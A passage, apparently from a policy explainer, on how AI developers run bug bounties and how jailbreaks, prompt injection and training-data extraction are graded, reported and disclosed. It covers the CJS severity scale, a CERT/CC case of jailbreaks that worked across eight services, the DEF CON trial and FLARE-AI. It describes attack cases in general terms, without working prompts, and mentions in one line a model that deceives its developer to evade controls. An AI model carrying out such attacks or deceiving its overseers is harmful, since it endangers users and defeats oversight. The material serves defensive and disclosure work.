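| OpenAI safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans. $7,500 | Excludes jailbreaks |
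| OpenAI biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology, starting with GPT-5.6. $50,000 | Covers only biology |
| Anthropic security (May 2026) | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Excludes them, but takes reports by email |
| Anthropic model safety (May 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology that get past its classifiers. $35,000 | Covers only biology, apart from occasional special rounds |
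| Anthropic cyber channel (July 2026) | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Unpaid | Covers only cybersecurity |
| Google AI (October 2025) | Attacks that change or leak a victim's data, or steal a model's parameters. $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Excludes them and asks for feedback through its products |
| Microsoft | Security flaws, which it rates by severity | Investigates some content, without a severity rating |
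| Meta (August 2026) | Ordinary security flaws, such as access to another user's account | Excludes them |
| SpaceXAI (August 2026) | Ordinary security flaws | Excludes them, but takes reports by email |

Meta's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but may still accept other attacks on a model. In July 2025 a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the bounty accepted privacy issues such as the extraction of training data.

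Both paid biology programmes admit researchers by application and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers, so they don't have to pay for thousands of failed attempts. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a form that people who aren't admitted can use to report universal biology jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that such people had nowhere safe to report these jailbreaks directly to developers. Given the form, that claim seems too strong in Anthropic's case, although the form comes with no promise of a reward.

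Researchers can also earn money from jailbreaks outside developers' bounty programmes. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Why most programmes exclude jailbreaks

Companies generally pay for attacks that harm another user, whatever technique the attacker used. If a stranger's email makes an assistant send out its user's files, that user is a victim just as in an ordinary hack, whereas someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock has not touched anyone else's account. Google's programme, for example, excludes prompt injection as such but accepts attacks that change a victim's data, which an attacker may do through prompt injection.

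Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from Google's programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its effect on other users hard to judge. Google pays whoever reports a bug first, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same bug. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for a given model, so stopping them all may be impossible. OpenAI took a similar view in the 2024 rules for its bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform like HackerOne. It said that safety issues are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

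When Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it kept the exclusion. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that people should report harmful content through the feedback tools in Google's products. These tools record the model version and the context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found them unsuitable for reporting a serious jailbreak. A user can click a thumbs-down button and label a reply as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the method. On a separate form for illegal content, Google warns that it may take no action. They also reject Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

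Training on a few examples could also help a company identify duplicate reports. The company could train its classifier on the first report, then treat a later one as a duplicate if the classifier already blocks it. The classifier might block a new method by accident, but the company would have to decide anyway whether a new report called for further work.

Google's point about the user's own session makes much less sense for instructions to build a weapon than for a rude joke, because the weapon might harm people who have never used the model. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks do harm, and they planned grants for selected researchers to study them. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most problems with duplicates and endless variations by paying only for universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields. Google could do the same without paying for every offensive reply.

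### Microsoft's severity table

Companies that accept a report still have to decide how serious it is. Microsoft publishes a table, often called a bug bar, that its staff use as a guide. The table rates security flaws by their consequences, and the staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. These are some of the ratings:

| Flaw | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that leaks another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | The victim does nothing | Critical |
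| Prompt injection that leaks another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | The victim has to click or do something else | Important |
| Reconstruction of training data | The data are confidential | Important |
| Reconstruction of training data | The data are public | Low |
| Copying a model's design or weights | The model is confidential | Critical |
| Extraction of another user's prompts | The prompts are confidential | Important |

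An attack that needs no click is worse because the victim has no chance to notice something odd and stop. For data leaks, the rating depends mostly on how secret the data were. By this standard, the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT might have rated only Low even though it recovered people's phone numbers, because much of the recovered text came from public web pages. The attacker also has to be reasonably sure that the information is real, so plausible but invented customer records don't count as a leak.

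Microsoft puts harmful content on a separate list, which includes election misinformation, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, inappropriate language and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When deciding whether to investigate a report, it considers how detailed the model's reply is, how the user got it and whether the information is available elsewhere. For weapons, the reply must contain information that isn't readily available to the public.

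The list has no severity ratings, so a swear word and instructions for a nerve agent have the same formal status. Microsoft's staff presumably don't treat them the same, but an outsider can't tell from the list how urgently the company would respond to either. A single scale for content would also be hard to devise, because the harm from election misinformation has little in common with the harm from a weapon. Microsoft says it classifies content this way "at this stage" and expects the categories to change.

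### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After officials restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic observed that governments and developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 it published an early draft of a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, prepared with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic scores each one on four axes:

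- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or tasks for which the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability scores 0.
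- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

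The assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous result, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak seldom works. They might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to patch the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine it with another known flaw.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a more severe rating because the attacker would have gained a great deal. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, because every scanner can already detect Log4Shell. The drop to zero doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, since it comes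 from a new calculation based on the tools now available.

Google (2023) used similar reasoning in the first rules for its AI bounty, which excluded harmful uses of a model that were already possible with other tools. Such comparisons help a company concentrate on jailbreaks that add to the danger, but they also mean that a competitor's model can lower the score of a company's jailbreaks. For example, the freely available Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out attacks without a jailbreak in the UK's tests, so a jailbreak that gives Fable 5 users no more than Kimi offers should score 0.

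The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably also have scored close to 0, since Anthropic found that less capable models could reproduce the results. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of that dispute, but this doesn't prove that the scale is biased, because many security professionals judged the bypass the same way. The officials worried that the bypass might also lead to something worse, which a score based on the technique's results so far can miss. The breadth axis addresses this concern only if somebody tests the technique on other tasks.

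### Criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the draft but warns against repeating mistakes made with ordinary software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. Many organisations used the basic score to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is important. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by this score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers these factors.

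The CJS scale also omits the circumstances in which a model is used. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. That is true if the attacker is trying to misuse the agent's access. Access matters less if the attacker uses a private account to write malware, because the damage then depends on what the model produces. The draft seems designed mainly for the private-account case, so a company that gives a model powerful tools would need to do a further assessment of its own.

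Resilient Cyber's other concern is that the companies writing the scale also make the models it rates. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to do this work. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), currently at version 0.8, which covers more kinds of flaw, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased. The other founding members include people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the change would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

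### Three hypothetical findings

Suppose three researchers each find a flaw that affects several companies' assistants. The first makes the assistants insult the user. The second has a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons. The third can make an assistant send private emails to a stranger without the user clicking anything, as in EchoLeak. The companies would probably respond as follows:

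| Company | Rude output | Universal biology jailbreak | Email leak without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes it | Pays $50,000 | Pays up to $7,500 as a safety issue, perhaps more as a security flaw |
| Anthropic | Excludes it | Pays up to $35,000 | Accepts it as a security flaw |
| Google | Refers it to product feedback | Refers it to product feedback | Pays up to $15,000 before bonuses |
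| Microsoft | May investigate it | May investigate it | Rates it Critical |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Exclude it | Exclude it | Accept it as a security flaw |

Companies have little reason to pay for a report that a model produced an insult. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes, for example, rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. Microsoft lists inappropriate language among its content problems, so it might look into such a report.

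The biology jailbreak gets the most varied treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay more for it than most people earn from a bug, if the researcher had joined the programme and the jailbreak passed the company's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten test questions from an empty chat without triggering moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

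SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models, but may not reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response.

The email leak is the easiest of the three findings to match to a bounty programme, because it resembles the flaws that security bounties were designed for. The reward at OpenAI may depend on which team handles the report, though. OpenAI's safety bounty expressly covers attacks in which outside text hijacks an agent and leaks a user's data, but it pays at most $7,500, while the security bounty pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw. None of the three findings would get a useful score on the CJS scale, since none is a jailbreak for cyberattacks.

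### OpenAI's 50% rule

For attacks that use outside text to hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the first half of 2026, argues that this threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon.

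OpenAI handles weapons jailbreaks in its biology bounty and states the 50% rule only for hijacked agents, so that example doesn't quite fit. But a similar problem arises with agents, because an attacker can send the same malicious email to thousands of them. The 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, would only just have qualified. As agents get better at resisting attacks, fewer attacks will work half the time, and the rule will exclude more of those that still sometimes work.

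It is reasonable for OpenAI to set some threshold, because staff who can't reproduce an attack can't easily find its cause or check that a patch works, and a single success might be a fluke. The rule may also be less strict in practice. The forum post quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts unreliable but high-impact attacks if the researcher can show they weren't flukes.

A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily create much work. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, a script that tries it 30 times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI could ask researchers to state the success rate and the number of attempts, then weigh the rate against the harm. An attack that leaks an entire inbox 5% of the time seems worth more than one that reliably leaks the subject line of one email.

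### Few payouts

According to the forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post says the programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI didn't announce it publicly until March 2026, so few people may have known about it for most of that time.

The post offers three explanations. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may be looking for flaws, or OpenAI may define valid reports narrowly to save money. The post describes the first as the most likely. But readers can't tell which is right from the number of payments without also knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why. In the first year of its generative AI bounty, Google received over 140 reports, about one in six of which led a product team to make a change, and paid more than $50,000. Google accepted these reports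 at a similar rate to those in its other bounties, which suggests that its staff weren't unusually strict about AI. OpenAI would need to publish comparable figures before outsiders could judge whether the same is true of its safety bounty.

The forum post suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and the amounts paid. This would save researchers from spending weeks on a flaw that turns out to be ineligible, and make it harder for a company to reject a valid report without explanation. The post also recommends that private programmes admit people without a track record in security, perhaps after a trial in a test environment. It proposes using language models to grade submissions, which could help with the extra work. However, people already use language models to write invalid reports, and an automated grader might accept some of them.

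OpenAI's higher rewards of November 2026 apply to its security bounty. They give people more reason to look for data theft and broken access controls, but not for most of the failures that the safety bounty covers.

### Developers as their own graders

The developer usually decides whether a report qualifies, how severe it is and how much to pay. Anthropic says it judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion" and uses an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this arrangement gives companies an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, says the companies listen but dispute how serious its findings are.

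This testimony comes from people with a stake in the outcome, and a company may also dispute a finding because the tester has overrated its severity. Still, outsiders can't tell who is right when the rubric is secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the company would include the case in published totals.

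A detailed rubric is safer to publish for some subjects than for others. In biology, a list of the facts that make an answer dangerous could help someone build a weapon. A company could show the full rubric to approved experts and publish only a general version. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has already published its criteria in the CJS draft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to join in.

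Assessors can't lower a CJS level, which limits one way of playing down a jailbreak. But a developer can still do this by giving low scores on the four axes, especially capability gain, where a 0 ends the assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent organisation to do the grading, using one standard for every company. The organisation would need access to dangerous model outputs and experts able to judge them, and developers would have to accept grades they disagreed with.

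## How flaws are reported, embargoed and published

After a developer has received and graded a report, someone must decide who else should learn of the flaw and when. The custom in software security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time or a fix. Language model researchers have borrowed this custom, although it relies on assumptions about flaws and fixes that are often untrue of models.

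### How software security does it

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed request makes a company's email server software return other people's messages. The researcher tells the company privately, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the attack. They agree on an *embargo*, a period in which neither side publishes anything about the flaw. When the engineers have a fix, the company releases it with an *advisory*, a public notice that lists the vulnerable versions and the update customers should install. The researcher can then publish the details and be credited with the discovery.

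If the company does nothing, the researcher publishes when the embargo ends, which gives the company a reason to hurry. Embargoes often last 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, adopted that period in 2014. Cattell and colleagues call 90 days standard practice and give the 2023 repeated-word attack on ChatGPT as an example. No law sets this period, and the researcher and the company can agree on a different one.

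Disclosure gets harder when several companies' products share a flaw, because the first company to announce a fix also shows attackers where to look in the other products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between in such cases since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff first check a report and decide whether to take it on. They then contact the vendor (the product's maker), help test patches, and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact. If the vendor never answers, the staff warn companies that build on its product, send a reminder and publish anyway.

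The 45-day rule dates from October 2000, when CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws whether or not a patch was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

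The policy also addresses the view that a vulnerability should be kept secret until it is fixed. In CERT/CC's experience, researchers without a responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists anonymous reporting through a coordinator as one option for researchers who fear a hostile vendor.

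### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

CERT/CC has also used this process for jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, each from a different reporter. One worked with almost identical wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of them. CERT/CC told five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, which offered the chatbot Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

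Because CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure, neither reporter had to find the right address at seven companies. But the notice it published is much less useful than an ordinary advisory, because readers can't tell which services had blocked the jailbreaks. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, yet the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. The other six companies are listed as having sent no statement, with their status unknown.

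DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving its model's protection. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same notice lists DeepSeek among the services on which it worked. This status seems to have depended on whether DeepSeek accepted that a jailbreak was a vulnerability, whereas in ordinary software it depends on whether a version contains the faulty code.

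CERT/CC published a few sentences describing each technique, without a working prompt, and considered both low severity on their own. That seems a reasonable compromise for a mild jailbreak, though a skilled reader could probably rebuild the attack from the description. For a universal jailbreak that works on biological weapons questions, even a description that short might reveal too much.

### When the embargo ends without a fix

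For ordinary software, publication is most useful once a fix exists, because customers who read the advisory can install it. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, because the developer changes the system for everyone at once, often quickly. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) makes the same point about online services in general. OpenAI took only five days to block the longer repeated sequences that Dropbox reported, so 90 days is generous for a patch.

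Ninety days can be far too short to fix a flaw. The 2025 book-extraction method still worked on some of the systems when its embargo ended. Nobody knows how to remove a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks altogether, so a researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish. But publishing as soon as the developer has patched one exploit helps readers develop the next variation.

A possible compromise, based on CERT/CC's exception for changes to standards, is a longer embargo that still has an end date. This suits memorised data better than jailbreaks, because a developer can at least plan to train the next model without the data. It doesn't help with published weights, since people will keep running old copies after the embargo ends.

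Researchers can reduce the danger of disclosing a flaw by publishing less detail. A company that has built an assistant on a model can remove the assistant's access to email once it knows that attackers can hijack it, and may not need to know more. Other developers need more detail to test their own models, but researchers can share it with them privately. Scientists usually need the prompts to check a claim, so withholding them makes published results harder to verify.

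It can also be unclear who should be told about a flaw. In a section of its guide titled "Who Owns an Algorithm?", CERT/CC recalls a notice about *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. All classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to them. The inventors of the method can't repair anyone's product, and nobody has a list of the products that use it. Prompt injection poses a similar problem because it threatens most products in which a language model reads text from strangers.

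A flaw in a product built around a language model is easier to handle than a flaw in the model itself. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities in the way products build their prompts. The most recent, from October 2026, is in GitLab, a tool for managing code. GitLab owns the software around the model, so it could repair that software and tell customers exactly which versions were vulnerable.

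### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of the process for machine learning, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It covers *flaws* rather than vulnerabilities, where a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Biased or unreliable answers can therefore count as flaws even if nobody attacks the model.

The definition only works if the developer has said what the model is for. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish this in an extended *model card*, a document that describes the model, and that they also list the known problems they don't expect to solve within a year. Suppose a developer states in the card that its malware detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless files. A single wrongly flagged file doesn't contradict the card, but a rate of 50 in 1,000 in a fair sample does.

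The reporter submits examples and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer may accept the report, reject it as out of scope, or object that the reporter picked only the failures. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter. If the report succeeds, the examples become an automatic regression test for later versions.

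The proposal covers more kinds of failure than most bug bounties and doesn't let the developer make the final decision. But the developer still writes the model card, and if it is vague or narrow, few flaws can be reported. Cattell and colleagues respond with a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a use reportable once enough people use the model that way, whether or not the developer planned for it. They don't say how many people would be enough. They focus on deciding what counts as a flaw and largely leave open when to publish a dangerous one.

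### The DEF CON trial

Organisers tried out the framework in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports about OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). The organisers had deliberately overstated OLMo's capabilities in its model card. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

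The judges asked whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card. They sent most reports back at the first check, typically because the participant had shown one bad reply rather than a systematic failure. To keep participants engaged, they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 prize, so the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

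One security engineer was frustrated by both decisions but kept talking to the judges, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies reward single examples, within limits, but build their programmes around systematic failures.

Two other reports show how much depends on documentation. A policy researcher got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it invented. OLMo's card seemed to permit legal advice, so the organisers added that the model isn't meant for it. This warns users who read the card, but OLMo will still give the advice. The judges also discovered that WildGuard, the filter around OLMo, was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still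 comply. Participants couldn't see this, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the filter had failed.

Reviewing the reports took a lot of work, and the judges needed help from people who knew law or could recognise a dangerous chemical. McGregor and colleagues compare reviewing each report to a small scientific peer review, and suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider disallowing that use. However, the software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide the attempts in which OLMo behaved well.

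The trial was easier for participants than ordinary disclosure, because they could walk over to the judges' table and volunteers helped them improve rejected reports. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, so the event was a poor test of the independent panel in the original proposal. McGregor and colleagues also say that what developers should disclose, and when, remains an open question.

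### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released in July 2026, provides a standard flaw report and a way to send it to many organisations at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the system to a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share what researchers find.

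Longpre and colleagues compared the forms used by 12 reporting systems, which had from seven to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but didn't ask separately for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, which engineers need to know to reproduce a problem. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although this affects how quickly a company must act. The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail.

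The team's answer is a form that changes according to what the reporter enters. Someone with a jailbreak that works on three companies' models would use it roughly like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, since even holding the evidence may be a crime.
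2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are required, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
3. From the systems the reporter names, the software finds the companies' policies and suggests where to send the report.
4. The software produces a file that other computers can process automatically. The reporter can keep it private or have it sent to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI stores no copy.

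If the reporter chooses CERT/CC, its staff review the report with a Carnegie Mellon team that handles AI security incidents. They can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, arrange disclosure and give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and complained about ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. The team corrected these problems, but it has not measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team also consulted mainly with organisations in North America and Europe.

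FLARE-AI can't make a company answer a report. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to many recipients also makes it more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of reports on unpatched flaws could attract attackers. Storing no central copy reduces this risk but doesn't protect the copies that recipients keep.

### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

The non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties are broad. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under the rules Anthropic had published by May 2026, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even a resolved one), the test questions, details of the classifiers or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may share or publish whatever participants submit.

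These agreements have no stated end, unlike embargoes in software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also find it unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell other companies whose models it also works on. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay.

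There is a good case for keeping some jailbreaks secret permanently. Even after a jailbreak is fixed, attackers can learn from it how to build the next one, or use it unchanged on another company's model. Details of the classifiers would also help attackers, and the test questions could reveal which facts a weapon-maker needs. If someone used a published jailbreak to build a biological weapon, a later patch would not undo the harm.

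Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a patch or a fixed period. They would also let researchers tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. The remaining disagreement is over general descriptions and private warnings, where the case for secrecy is much weaker. Telling a second developer about a jailbreak that works on its model adds some risk of a leak, but without the warning, that developer may not know it has anything to patch.

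Anthropic's channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. It requires no NDA, and researchers may tell other companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these rules are looser than the biology rules because the government's suspension of Fable 5 put pressure on Anthropic. Publishing about biology may also be more dangerous, but that would not explain why the biology rules lack a clear exception for warning other developers.

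Strict agreements may drive away the people companies most want to hear from. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish on X instead, and commenters on the forum Hacker News mostly disliked the terms of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. A few forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled researchers do, but CERT/CC gave much the same warning about software, based on long experience.

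In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the independent organisation that would grade jailbreaks to serve as a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check who the reporters are, and then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help reporters publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how long each company took to respond.

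Such a body could decide who hears about a jailbreak, which no single company's programme can do. It would also hold a collection of working attacks on the most capable models, so it would need very good security. Its staff would still have to decide what to publish if an embargo ended before every company had a reliable patch.

Companies would also have to cooperate. Barton-Cooper says SpaceXAI sent only an automatic reply to Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapons report, an account published without a response from the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026, later withdrawn, for SB 3444, a bill to limit it. This does not show that any company ignored a report for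 this reason, and an unanswered warning might look even worse in court.

### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement for sharing information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to exchange jailbreaks and the data they use to train their safeguards, much as makers of driverless cars might share crash data. One company's report could then protect several others with little extra effort.

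The rules of Anthropic's biology programme seem to allow this. Anthropic can share participants' submissions for its safety research and related purposes, although participants need permission to pass on a jailbreak themselves.

It is unclear how often companies do so. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Private exchanges would leave little evidence, though, so Forum members may share more than is publicly known. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement, which it could do without revealing any jailbreak. The agreement also covers only members, while the jailbreaks that CERT/CC handled in 2025 worked on nearly every major chatbot.

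### What the law requires

Laws in North America and Europe now require some reports to the authorities. These laws mostly cover *incidents*, in which something has gone wrong in the world, rather than flaws that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited.

| Rule | What companies must report | Who must report, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, without undue delay |
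| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | Providers of high-risk AI systems, generally within 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | Makers of software and connected devices, with a first warning within 24 hours, since September 11, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Developers of the largest models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

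The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biology and tells only the developer, and nobody misuses it, none of the reporting duties in the table clearly applies. A developer that has signed the code might have to update the risk report it gives the EU's AI Office if the jailbreak seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. That duty depends on the developer's own risk assessment, in which the researcher has no part.

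If criminals hid instructions in emails to steal files through an assistant installed on customers' computers, the assistant's maker would probably have to report this under the Cyber Resilience Act, because attackers would be exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, which covers products and the online services they depend on. The Act will also require makers of covered products to have a coordinated disclosure policy from December 2027, which is the closest thing they will have to a duty to handle researchers' reports properly.

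If someone used a jailbreak to kill people, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could apply. SB 53 has a higher threshold for this sort of harm, covering only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

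In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities set up under an executive order that President Trump issued on June 2. It pools reports of software flaws, picks out the most urgent and coordinates repairs across essential infrastructure, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) links it to the growing ability of AI models to find and exploit such flaws. Gold Eagle differs from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, because a jailbreak of a model is a different kind of problem from a software flaw.

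Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller (2026) reported in August, in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

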